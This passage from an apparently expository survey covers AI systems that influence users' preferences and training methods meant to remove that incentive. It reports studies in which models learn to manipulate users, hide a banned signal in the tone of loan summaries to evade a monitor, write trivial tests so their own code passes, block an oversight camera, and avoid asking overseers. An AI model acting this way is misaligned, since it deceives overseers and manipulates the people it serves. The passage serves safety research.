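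The Minecraft assistant could only move and place or break blocks, so it could not ask questions in words and instead reduced its uncertainty by watching the person. When it had built some walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a task, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed the task by the end of the conversation. They expect such a chatbot to ask clarifying questions, because a complex task takes more than a message or two to describe. They think RLHF discourages such questions by rewarding single replies.

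The theory of assistance games is still incomplete. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that earlier algorithms, including AssistanceZero, perform well in experiments but have not been proven to learn optimal play, and that finding the best joint strategy is intractable in general.

Even an assistant that solved an assistance game perfectly would have no reason to ask permission before changing what someone wants. The user's goal in these games is drawn once at the start and stays fixed, so the assistant's actions can change the world and what the assistant knows, but not the goal. In the proposed chatbot training, the judge would use the original task description, so talking the simulated user into an easier task would earn nothing. That removes one motive for manipulation. But the training could not reward the chatbot for asking before it changed what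 the user wanted, because the user's goal never changes in the model.

One co-author of the consent proposal dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. An assistant unsure of this person's tastes has a reason to ask, "Do you like mushrooms?" The person says no, and the assistant leaves mushrooms out from then on. A request for permission would be "Shall I try to get you to like mushrooms?", and the person might say yes. An assistant can know what someone likes now without knowing whether they would accept a change.

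A designer could include a person's wish to like mushrooms in the hidden goal, which would give the assistant a reason to find out about it. But the model would treat that wish as fixed too. Ashton and Franklin warn that a recommender could try to change people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, to legitimize changing their preferences. The assistant would also stop asking once it was confident of the answer. People may want a say in how they change even when a system can predict their answer, and an assistance game gives no weight to their having a say unless the designer adds it to the goal.

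### Whether users or raters would reward asking

Commercial pressure might give companies a reason to ask first. People who find out that a feed has changed them may resent it and leave, and the company then loses their future clicks. In the long run, asking could therefore benefit the company, just as honest headlines do in the clickbait example.

With the numbers in Bob's case, resentment makes asking the best plan only if it drives away a very large share of users. Suppose that some users leave immediately if the system shows them a first conspiracy theory without asking, and that it earns nothing more from them. Influencing users at once still beats doing nothing unless more than 78% of them leave. Above 78%, the best plan is to ask and obey the answer, provided that at least 2% of users say yes and the system earns 700 from each user who does.

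The objection also depends on people still minding the influence after it has changed them. Bob the conspiracy theorist doesn't mind, and Alice approved of what her assistant had done. People mostly resent influence that fails or that they notice. A system trained to avoid losing users might learn to ask first, but it might also learn to influence them more gradually, so that nobody has a reason to leave.

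Human raters who consider asking courteous could reward it more directly. Suppose they add a bonus to Bob's scores whenever the system asks. If the bonus is more than 100, the system will ask. But it receives the bonus whether or not it obeys a refusal, and ignoring Bob still earns 610 more than obeying him, so it will ask and then ignore his refusal. To prevent this, the reward has to depend on what the system does after Bob answers, which raters who judge one reply at a time may never see.

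A chatbot may ask first out of habit, even if its reward gives it no reason to, because language models learn from text written by people, who often ask permission. This is a good reason not to predict that chatbots will never ask. But training can weaken such habits. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings mostly behaved well at first, and their behaviour deteriorated within a few rounds. Human habits are also a poor guide here, because people seldom ask before they try to change a friend's mind.

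### How often assistants ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often chatbots ask a simpler kind of question, one that checks what the user means. It used a language model to label the turns in real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The chatbots sought or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, and users in 6% of theirs. Users asked nearly sixteen times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots. In 45% of turns, the chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, which may be a way of covering several interpretations without asking which is right.

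A rate of 2% is not low in itself, since people who played the assistant in a comparison set asked for clarification just as rarely. But users had to correct these people in only 3% of turns, compared with 18% for the chatbots. This suggests that the chatbots guessed wrong more often, though the comparison is rough because the conversations covered different tasks.

Models sometimes fail to ask even when they can tell that a question is unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year given. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, although they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply told to respond, the models almost always answered, and even those most inclined to ask for clarification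 did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. They asked even less when given background documents.

Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards answers people rate as helpful. Their explanation fits the argument about the value of an answer, but they did not test it by changing the training. The models were also fairly old, with the newest from the GPT-4.1 generation.

Later work on programming suggests that greater ability does not by itself solve the problem. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming tasks, then told six advanced models to ask a question if anything was ambiguous and otherwise to write the code. Extra reasoning improved the code but did little to help the models spot what was missing, and their questioning got much worse as more details were removed. *AgentAbstain* (2026)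 summarises similar results from other tests. In one, ten models asked too few questions, and the problem worsened as conversations grew longer. In another, agents tended to make up missing details that they needed to use a tool.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks much more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which the agent paused to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex goals, according to the software company Cosmic, the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* says Anthropic trains Claude to pause and ask, so developers can teach a model to do this if they set out to.

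Darwin AI lists the agent's most common reasons for stopping as offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying vague requests (13%). Answers to these questions help the agent complete the task, so they are useful to a system rewarded for completing tasks. None of these studies counted how often an assistant asks before it tries to change what someone wants.

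## Training methods that remove the incentive to influence

Ordinary training gives an AI system no reason to ask before it changes what people want. Several researchers have instead tried to train systems that gain nothing from such changes. These systems would still respond to users' preferences, since a feed that ignored what people like would be useless, but they would not try to shape those preferences to earn reward. For example, a feed would not choose today's post to change what its user likes tomorrow.

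Being indifferent to changes in users' preferences is different from trying to keep those preferences constant. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system with an incentive to preserve people's preferences would have a reason to prevent natural changes, such as those caused by good arguments or evidence. If Bob's sister talks him out of a conspiracy theory, an indifferent system starts serving his new tastes.

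### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Causal influence diagrams use arrows to show how a system's decisions affect the world and the system's reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive over a variable if controlling that variable is a way for it to obtain reward.

Let $G$ be the total reward and $o$ what the system observes before it decides. Let $G_{X(d)}$ be the total in a hypothetical world where the variable $X$ takes the value that some decision $d$ would have given it, while the system's actual decision has all its other effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some $d$ makes the average gap between the two totals different from zero:

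$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,G - G_{X(d)} \;\big|\; o\,\big] \neq 0$$

In Bob's case, the system's best plan under real-time reward is to show him conspiracy theories for ten steps, for a total reward of 800. If it showed him the same items but his opinions developed as they would have if it had done nothing, he would stay in his natural state and score every item −100, for a total of −1,000. The plan gets a high reward only because it changes Bob's opinions, so the system has an incentive to control them.

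Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the reward. The diagram is therefore enough to show that such an incentive is possible, even without the numbers. In a feed that chooses posts to maximise clicks, such a path leads from the posts through the user's later opinions to the clicks. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but the system cannot control them because no arrow leads from the posts to those opinions.

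A path shows only that some set of numbers would produce the incentive, not how strong the incentive is in a particular feed. The analyst also has to know what affects what before drawing the arrows.

A designer can keep changes in a user's opinions from affecting the reward, even though posts will inevitably affect those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the feed for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The feed would still be trained to show posts the user wants, but changing the user's preferences would not increase its reward. The click model's predictions must not reflect the effects of earlier posts, so they propose training it on how people respond to each post when they see it alone.

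Carey and colleagues add that removing an incentive over one variable achieves little if another variable can act as a proxy for it. Suppose a designer removes the incentive to influence political opinions but lets the feed build users' loyalty to the site. If angry partisans are the most loyal users, the feed may still turn people into them.

Like the initial reward, this design scores by original preferences, so it has the same weakness. It can still change people as a side effect, as happened to Derek.

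### Incentives that stay hidden until the training changes

A simpler remedy is to make the system myopic, so that it never learns from the later rewards that changing a user would bring. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliable this is. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's results. A training method reveals the incentive if it would teach the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and hides it otherwise. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a feed could predict clicks more accurately if unpredictable users left, so it has an incentive to drive them away. Myopic training may hide that incentive. Even if training reveals it, the system may not pursue it because it is too weak to find out how.

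A system's failure to pursue an incentive is therefore only weak evidence that its training didn't reveal that incentive. Krueger and colleagues devised two tests simple enough that a system would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed.

In the first test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. A program that learns to guess above 0.5 gives up accuracy now to make later predictions easier.

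The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Training counts only the current reward, so a myopic agent should defect.

Standard training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique in which many copies of a system learn in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. The reward stayed the same and each learner was still myopic, but large populations often failed the tests, especially when replacements were frequent.

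Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons why selection can favour agents that give up immediate reward for a later benefit. When selection happens after several steps, it favours learners whose earlier sacrifices have already paid off. Even when it happens after every step, an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation, and selection copies it. A similar correlation misled Q-learning, even without a population. From starting conditions chosen to bring out the problem, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time.

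Context swapping is meant to remove the incentive to influence by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive in that copy, which then outscores it. The method brought results on both tests close to those of standard training. However, with only ten learners and selection after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

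The method did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and those who liked what they saw visited more often. The recommender learned only to predict which article a user would pick. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weak systems could not exploit the incentive.

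Context swapping did not noticeably reduce this drift. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit the simulation, because the copies start with the same users but become different over time, so the best recommendation in one copy may be wrong in another. But in the two tests, the same behaviour is best in every copy.

The drift was built into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show how much real feeds change people. It does show that a designer can't infer a system's incentives from its reward alone. A company that tries several versions of a feed and keeps the most successful one is doing something like population-based training, and could reveal an incentive that stayed hidden when each version was trained on its own.

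### Scoring actions as though they left preferences alone

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to remove the incentive from the objective itself. The method is for "delicate state", meaning parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. A user's political views are an example, because ranking them at all may be unethical, and a designer who tried might do it badly.

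The method has the following steps:

1. The designer divides the world into delicate state $Z$, such as the user's preferences, and robust state $S$, such as how much bandwidth the user's videos consume.
2. In the causal influence diagram, the designer deletes the arrows through which the system's present and future actions reach $Z$, including those that pass through $S$.
3. The designer picks a default action $\bar{a}$ and estimates $Z_{\bar{a}}$, the course that the delicate state would have taken after it.
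4. A simulation scores each possible action $a$ as though the delicate state had followed that course, while the robust state responds to $a$ as usual.
5. Training maximises this score.

The resulting path-specific objective is the total reward given action $a$, the policy $\pi$ that the system expects to follow afterwards, and the imputed preferences:

$$G_{\pi,\, a,\, Z_{\bar{a}}}$$

The altered diagram has no path from the action through $Z$ to the reward, so by the path criterion the system has no instrumental control incentive over $Z$.

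Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them and earns 10. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate and assumes that they stay where they are, the short path appears blocked whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path.

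If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt regard this as desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes it had no incentive to cause. But it would also have no incentive to help the person out of the water. Likewise, a feed trained this way would serve a user who had been radicalised elsewhere, regardless of how that had happened.

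The results depend on how the designer estimates the default course of users' preferences. The most principled method is to simulate how preferences would develop under a trusted policy. A cruder method assumes a rule for how they normally change. The crudest freezes them at their present values, roughly as the model of original preferences does for clicks, but these values soon become outdated if people change much on their own.

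None of these estimates can come from an ordinary experiment once the effects extend over more than one step. The score describes a world in which bandwidth is what it would be if the user had seen a post, but the user's opinions are what they would be if they had not. No real user is in that position, so the designer needs a simulator or further causal assumptions. Beliefs are also hard to observe.

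Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation, with 20 recommenders, 2,000 steps and a round of selection every ten steps. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a site may earn loyalty by serving people well. To select the best recommenders, they scored each one as though users' interests had stayed at their starting values, developed under random recommendations, or followed a simple rule that made each user's favourite topic slightly more attractive at every step.

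Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests. The one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. The recommenders were about as accurate as before, loyalty changed as fast as without the method, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping at first seemed to work, but it ended with more drift than ordinary training. It slowed learning early on but later made the recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often.

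The path-specific objective did not stop the drift, though. Users' interests changed somewhat even when recommendations were random, because people in this simulation always come to like what they see.

### The assumption of stability

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily with the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions.

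Beliefs would be unstable if the content that most interests a person also radicalised them. A feed would then radicalise its users by showing them what they find interesting, even if it had no incentive to change them.

Bob's case is unstable in this way. The system's actions affect only Bob's opinions, so under a path-specific objective it compares only immediate rewards. If he starts in his natural state, doing nothing gives a reward of 10 and showing him a conspiracy theory gives −100, so the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, showing him another theory gives 100 and doing nothing gives −100, so the system shows him the theory. This keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and the system repeats the choice indefinitely, even though it gains nothing from his later opinions. He would have recovered after a single step of inaction.

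Proving that a state is stable is much harder than proving that it is unstable, which takes only one bad case. Any state that deliberate action can damage is unstable under some behaviour, so stability is a matter of degree and depends on what the system is likely to do. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that earlier proposals, including context swapping and the separate click model, assumed stability without acknowledging it.

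### Learning a reward that the system cannot steer

The methods so far assume that the reward is given, but an assistant may have to learn from people what it should pursue. If it earns reward while it is still learning, it may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. The reward is 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

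Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can shift, on average, which reward function it ends up with. A stronger safeguard is to make the process uninfluenceable, so that the right reward function $R$ depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, and the learner's history $h$ matters only as evidence about those facts:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

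A process can fail this test without being riggable. Suppose a chess program plays white, and a coin toss decides whether it is rewarded when white wins or when black wins. The program can reverse which colour's win is rewarded. If it would have been rewarded for winning, it can switch to being rewarded for losing, which is far easier. If the coin also decides which colour the program plays, so that it would always have been rewarded for winning, then making this switch helps it every time, although each reward function remains equally likely.

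Armstrong and colleagues make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour can write the message itself. If the agent must instead maximise what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, writing the message doesn't change its goal. For a personal assistant, this would mean serving the wishes the user would have expressed without it.

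They tested this in a small grid where an agent could walk to either parent, to money (worth 10 to a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and lost 0.1 per step. The counterfactual agent treated the mother's answer as correct, and both agents' scores in the table use that standard.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate of its reward | Its actual reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
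|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, all combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the agent asks a question whose answer it already knows, because "banker" becomes its official goal only once it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids asking. Until someone tells it to be a doctor, it gives each career a weight of one half, and half of the banker's reward is worth more to it than all of the doctor's. So a system that learns its reward from people can have a reason not to ask them, apart from the time a question takes.

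To make a learning process uninfluenceable, designers have to settle nearly everything beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the process while the system is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Alice could not simply revise her instructions to her assistant, because the assistant might have talked her into it. The designer would also have to define exactly what counts as asking and what counts as an answer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to correct.

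### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Making a system myopic prevents it from planning long-term influence, but it also makes it blind to long-term harm, as with clickbait. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefit without the drawback. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, an overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be in the future, and the system maximises only the reward for its present action:

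$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\left(r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i))\right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. A feed might gain reward from a click on a misleading headline but lose more in approval, because the overseer expects readers to be disappointed. The reward for each step does not include later clicks, so gradually making users more predictable brings the feed no reward unless the overseer approves of each step.

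Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method on behaviour that is rewarded only after several steps. Two of their experiments gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a chance to influence a later evaluation or decision, but none involved a user's preferences.

In one experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its code scored well even though it was bad. With MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

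In the other, the model summarised loan applications and then approved or rejected them from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. MONA prevented this with the same rewards, although the monitor could not detect the hidden signal.

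In a third experiment, an agent in a grid world could earn extra reward by blocking a camera. An agent that looked only one step ahead did not block it, while agents with longer horizons did. When the overseer's approval was noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do its job well, but even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which it did well without blocking the camera.

The protection depends on what the approval is based on. In the loan task, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also tried basing it on results, by having a frozen copy of the model finish each case and rewarding the summary according to the decision. The model went back to hiding nationality in its tone. For a feed or a chatbot, this implies that the overseer must judge a post or reply by its expected effects, before seeing how the user responds. If the overseer asked Bob afterwards whether he was glad to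 have seen the conspiracy theories, the system would again have an incentive to change him.

*MONA* conflicts with proposals to reduce sycophancy by showing raters the simulated outcome of a reply. Those proposals address flattery that earns reward in a single step, which MONA cannot prevent. A system trained with MONA still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its present action, so if the user is the overseer, a persuasive reply can win approval immediately.

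MONA also reduces performance, because the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could still detect and correct. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests a more practical source of approval, though still in the grid world rather than on people's preferences. It trains one model to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, builds the approval from both, and compares this with perfect, noisy and wrongly specified approval.

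### Side effects and poor explanations

One objection to all these methods is that people may care more about how a system changes them than about whether it had an incentive to. A user whom a feed radicalises by accident is no better off than one it radicalises to get clicks. The objection is right about the harm, and the recommender simulation supports it, because users' interests drifted under every method.

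Still, side effects and incentives require different precautions. A system with an incentive to influence users keeps searching for the changes in them that best serve its objective, and it may get better at this as it becomes more capable. Side effects don't come from such a search, but Bob's case shows that they can be just as persistent. A designer who removes the incentive therefore still needs to measure how far users' preferences are moving and limit that movement.

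Byrnes's objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* also applies to these methods, because a system indifferent to what people conclude may explain things badly. Byrnes wants an advanced AI to behave like a disagreeable nerd who notices where people are confused and works out how to set them straight. Such an AI is trying to change what the listener believes, and people's beliefs are hard to separate from their desires.

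A path-specific objective could partly answer this objection, because the designer chooses which parts of the mind to treat as delicate. For example, a medical assistant could earn reward when a patient understands the risks of an operation, while the objective ignores any effect on whether the patient wants the operation. The assistant would then have an incentive to explain the risks clearly but not to push the patient towards a particular choice.

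This requires measuring understanding separately from agreement. For example, a patient who states the risks correctly but still refuses the operation would have to count as a success. Such a measure seems feasible for medical risks, but much less so for moral or political questions, where people often take disagreement as a sign of misunderstanding.

### Why indifferent systems do not ask permission

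A system trained by one of these methods has little reason to ask users before it changes them. Take the person who dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A path-specific objective that treats tastes as delicate scores every meal as though the person's tastes had followed their default course. Whether the person would welcome a change does not affect any score, so the system gains nothing by asking, "Shall I try to get you to like mushrooms?" It will not try to change the person's tastes, even though the person would have said yes. If its meals happen to change them anyway, it has no reason to tell the person.

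An uninfluenceable learner asks questions when it is unsure of its goal. In the grid, when the parents' views were unknown, the counterfactual agent walked past the money and the stethoscope to consult the mother. But it asked her what to pursue, and her answer could not give it permission to alter anyone's wishes. Under MONA, a system would learn to ask for permission if its overseer valued permission and approved of asking for it, but the method does not require the overseer to value it.

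## Limits on how far preferences may move from a baseline

Removing a system's incentive to influence users does not prevent it from changing their preferences as a side effect, so a designer may also want to limit that change directly. This requires a baseline, which is a way the user's preferences could have developed that the designer is willing to treat as safe. The system then loses reward as the user's preferences move away from the baseline.

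### Four candidate baselines

The simplest baseline is the person's initial preferences. Under this baseline, every later difference is suspect, even if the person would have changed anyway. Suppose a girl joins a video site at 13 and has lost interest in cartoons by 18. This change counts against the site, although she would have outgrown cartoons without it. Penalising the site for the change would give it a reason to keep her watching them.

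Inaction is a better baseline in this case, because it compares her with the person she would have become if the system had done nothing. However, it treats everyone else's influence as safe. Suppose a cult is recruiting a student online, and she would join if her AI assistant did nothing. If the assistant warns her and she loses interest, her preferences have moved away from the baseline. An assistant that had to keep her preferences close to the baseline would let the cult recruit her.

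A news feed has no obvious "do nothing" option to serve as a baseline, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a recommender that picks items at random. Their ideal baseline is how preferences would develop in a user who could see and process all the content and had full control over the changes. Nobody can observe such a user, but a random feed at least removes the recommender's choices.

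A baseline of randomly chosen items still depends on what the site stocks. If most of its videos promote conspiracy theories, a random feed may turn users into conspiracy theorists, and a feed that prevented this would count as a departure from the safe baseline. The baseline also misjudges changes that depend on seeing items in a particular order. A random feed would rarely teach anyone Spanish, so if a user came to love Spanish films after a well-planned series of lessons, the change would be classed as undue influence.

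The fourth candidate is what a person would conclude after ideal reflection, and influence towards those conclusions counts as counsel. Unlike the other baselines, it allows an AI to help people become wiser than they would have been without it. But it classifies influence only by the conclusions people reach. If Bob would reject conspiracy theories on reflection, a chatbot that used lies to frighten him out of them would count as giving counsel.

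In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes raises doubts about such reflection, including whether a person given infinite time would go mad and how many people would arrive at true beliefs. In the 2024 paper about Bob, Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Roderick Firth, who held that an ideal observer would have to be omniscient, which means that no real person can report what such an observer would want.

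Even a correct answer could lead to harm. If Derek still ranked poetry above happiness after ideal reflection, an assistant that used his conclusions as its standard would push him into a life he hates.

### Predicting how a feed would change its users

The 2022 paper tests two of these baselines, initial preferences and random recommendations. Its larger aim is to let a company estimate how a new feed would change people before releasing it. For this, Carroll and colleagues train a model of users on records of past behaviour:

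1. The model receives the items that earlier feeds offered a user and the items the user chose.
2. It outputs probabilities for the user's preferences at the next step.
3. An assumed choice rule combines these preferences with the next set of items to give probabilities for the user's next choice.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it gives high probability to the choices users actually made.

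The company can then simulate a new feed. The model predicts a user's preferences, the feed offers items, and the model simulates the user's choice. The simulation adds the items and the choice to the record and repeats. Many such runs show how a whole population's preferences would develop.

An earlier feed will already have changed some users' preferences, so their present preferences are a poor starting point for a baseline. A separate network therefore estimates their initial preferences from their later choices. Another predicts how those initial preferences would have developed if the users had seen a different feed all along.

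The designer has to supply the choice rule, since clicks alone do not reveal what people want. In the experiments, the probability that a user with preferences $u$ chooses an item $x$ is

$$P(x) \propto q(x)\, e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}$$

where $q(x)$ is the item's share of what the feed is offering, $x \cdot u$ measures how well the item fits the user's preferences, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the user picks what fits best. This is less than earlier simulations assumed, because they also specified by hand how preferences change.

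### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues list some "safe shifts", changes in preferences that they trust not to be particularly problematic, rather than trying to define a bad change. They flag a feed for further investigation if it shifts users' preferences in a very different way from those on the list. Because the list is incomplete, the method will sometimes penalise harmless feeds.

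They measure the distance between a user's actual preferences $u_t$ and the safe ones $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ by the items $x_t$ that the user chooses:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

The distance is large when the user likes items they would not have liked on the safe course. For example, it would be large for Bob, who enjoys conspiracy theories he would have disliked if the system had left him alone.

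The training objective is total engagement minus a weighted distance from each of the two baselines. Rearranging the terms gives

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t \cdot u_t + \nu_1\, x_t \cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big]$$

where $u_0$ stands for the initial preferences, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for those the user would have had with a random feed, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ for the weights. The recommender thus earns reward for an item to the extent that it suits the user as they are, as they were, and as they would have become with random recommendations. The experiments gave the three scores equal weight, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a way to hedge between reasonable definitions of value.

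The measure misses some changes because it counts only items the user chose. If a feed that never shows opera makes someone lose interest in opera, the distance may not increase.

### The simulated cohort

Real people's preferences cannot be observed directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users. The simulation represents each user's preferences and each item as a direction on a circle. An item scores highest when it points the same way as the user's preferences and scores negatively when it points the opposite way. The users' preferences start around 130°.

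The simulated users' preferences change by a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people choose their preferences. Users tend to adopt preferences that let them enjoy what they expect to see, and they expect future feeds to resemble the current one. They also choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80°, and much more so near 270°. A recommender can get more engagement from consistent users, so it gains most by moving people to 270°. The simulation is thus built to include the incentive Russell worried about, which is to make users more predictable.

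With a random feed, users' preferences stayed fairly spread out but drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained over a long horizon drove them towards 270°. A myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less strongly.

The table shows how well the chosen items suited each set of preferences, summed over the whole interaction. The first column of figures is ordinary engagement. The first four recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the last two on the learned model of them. All six recommenders' scores use the users' true preferences.

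| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long horizon, no penalty, learned model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
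| Long horizon, penalty, learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its items had almost no value when judged by users' initial preferences, and negative value when judged by the preferences they would have had with a random feed. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might not consider a loss of about 30% slight.

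The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so the rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked, but not that the sum measures what users care about. The unpenalised recommenders provide better evidence for that. The long-horizon one moved users furthest from where they began, and the sum ranks it below the myopic one.

The penalised recommender's items suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so its distance from the initial preferences is negative by the paper's formula. A recommender can evidently gain by serving people's past tastes at the expense of their current ones. The initial baseline, if used alone, would reward a system that actively keeps preferences static, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge nobody wants.

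### Training on a model of the users

The results with the learned model matter most for practical use, because a company could not safely let an untested recommender learn by interacting with real people. The penalty worked almost as well with this model, raising the sum from 3.36 to 15.52.

The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, mainly because it put the score by random-feed preferences at 1.48 when the true score was −1.83. It still ranked the penalised recommender far higher, but a company that relied on the estimate would have thought the unpenalised one much less harmful than it was.

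The training data also suited the task. Half of the 10,000 records came from a feed that offered a fully mixed selection four times out of five, which closely resembles the random baseline. A commercial platform may have few such records, although Carroll and colleagues expect real data to come from many different feeds. The model's predictions stayed accurate when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong, but got worse as the error grew.

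Carroll and colleagues list several other limits. They designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would benefit from changing users' preferences, which may not be true everywhere. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and a model might need far more data, and more varied data, to capture this. Finally, "preferences" in the paper means whatever explains a user's next choice, which may differ from what the user wants in the long run, so if someone keeps clicking on things they regret, the method would protect that habit.

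### Objectives that compare the system with inaction

The paper about Bob extends the idea with three objectives that use inaction as the baseline. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows exactly how people would change, so any remaining failures come from the objectives themselves.

The natural-shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step if the system had done nothing:

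$$U_{\text{NS}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

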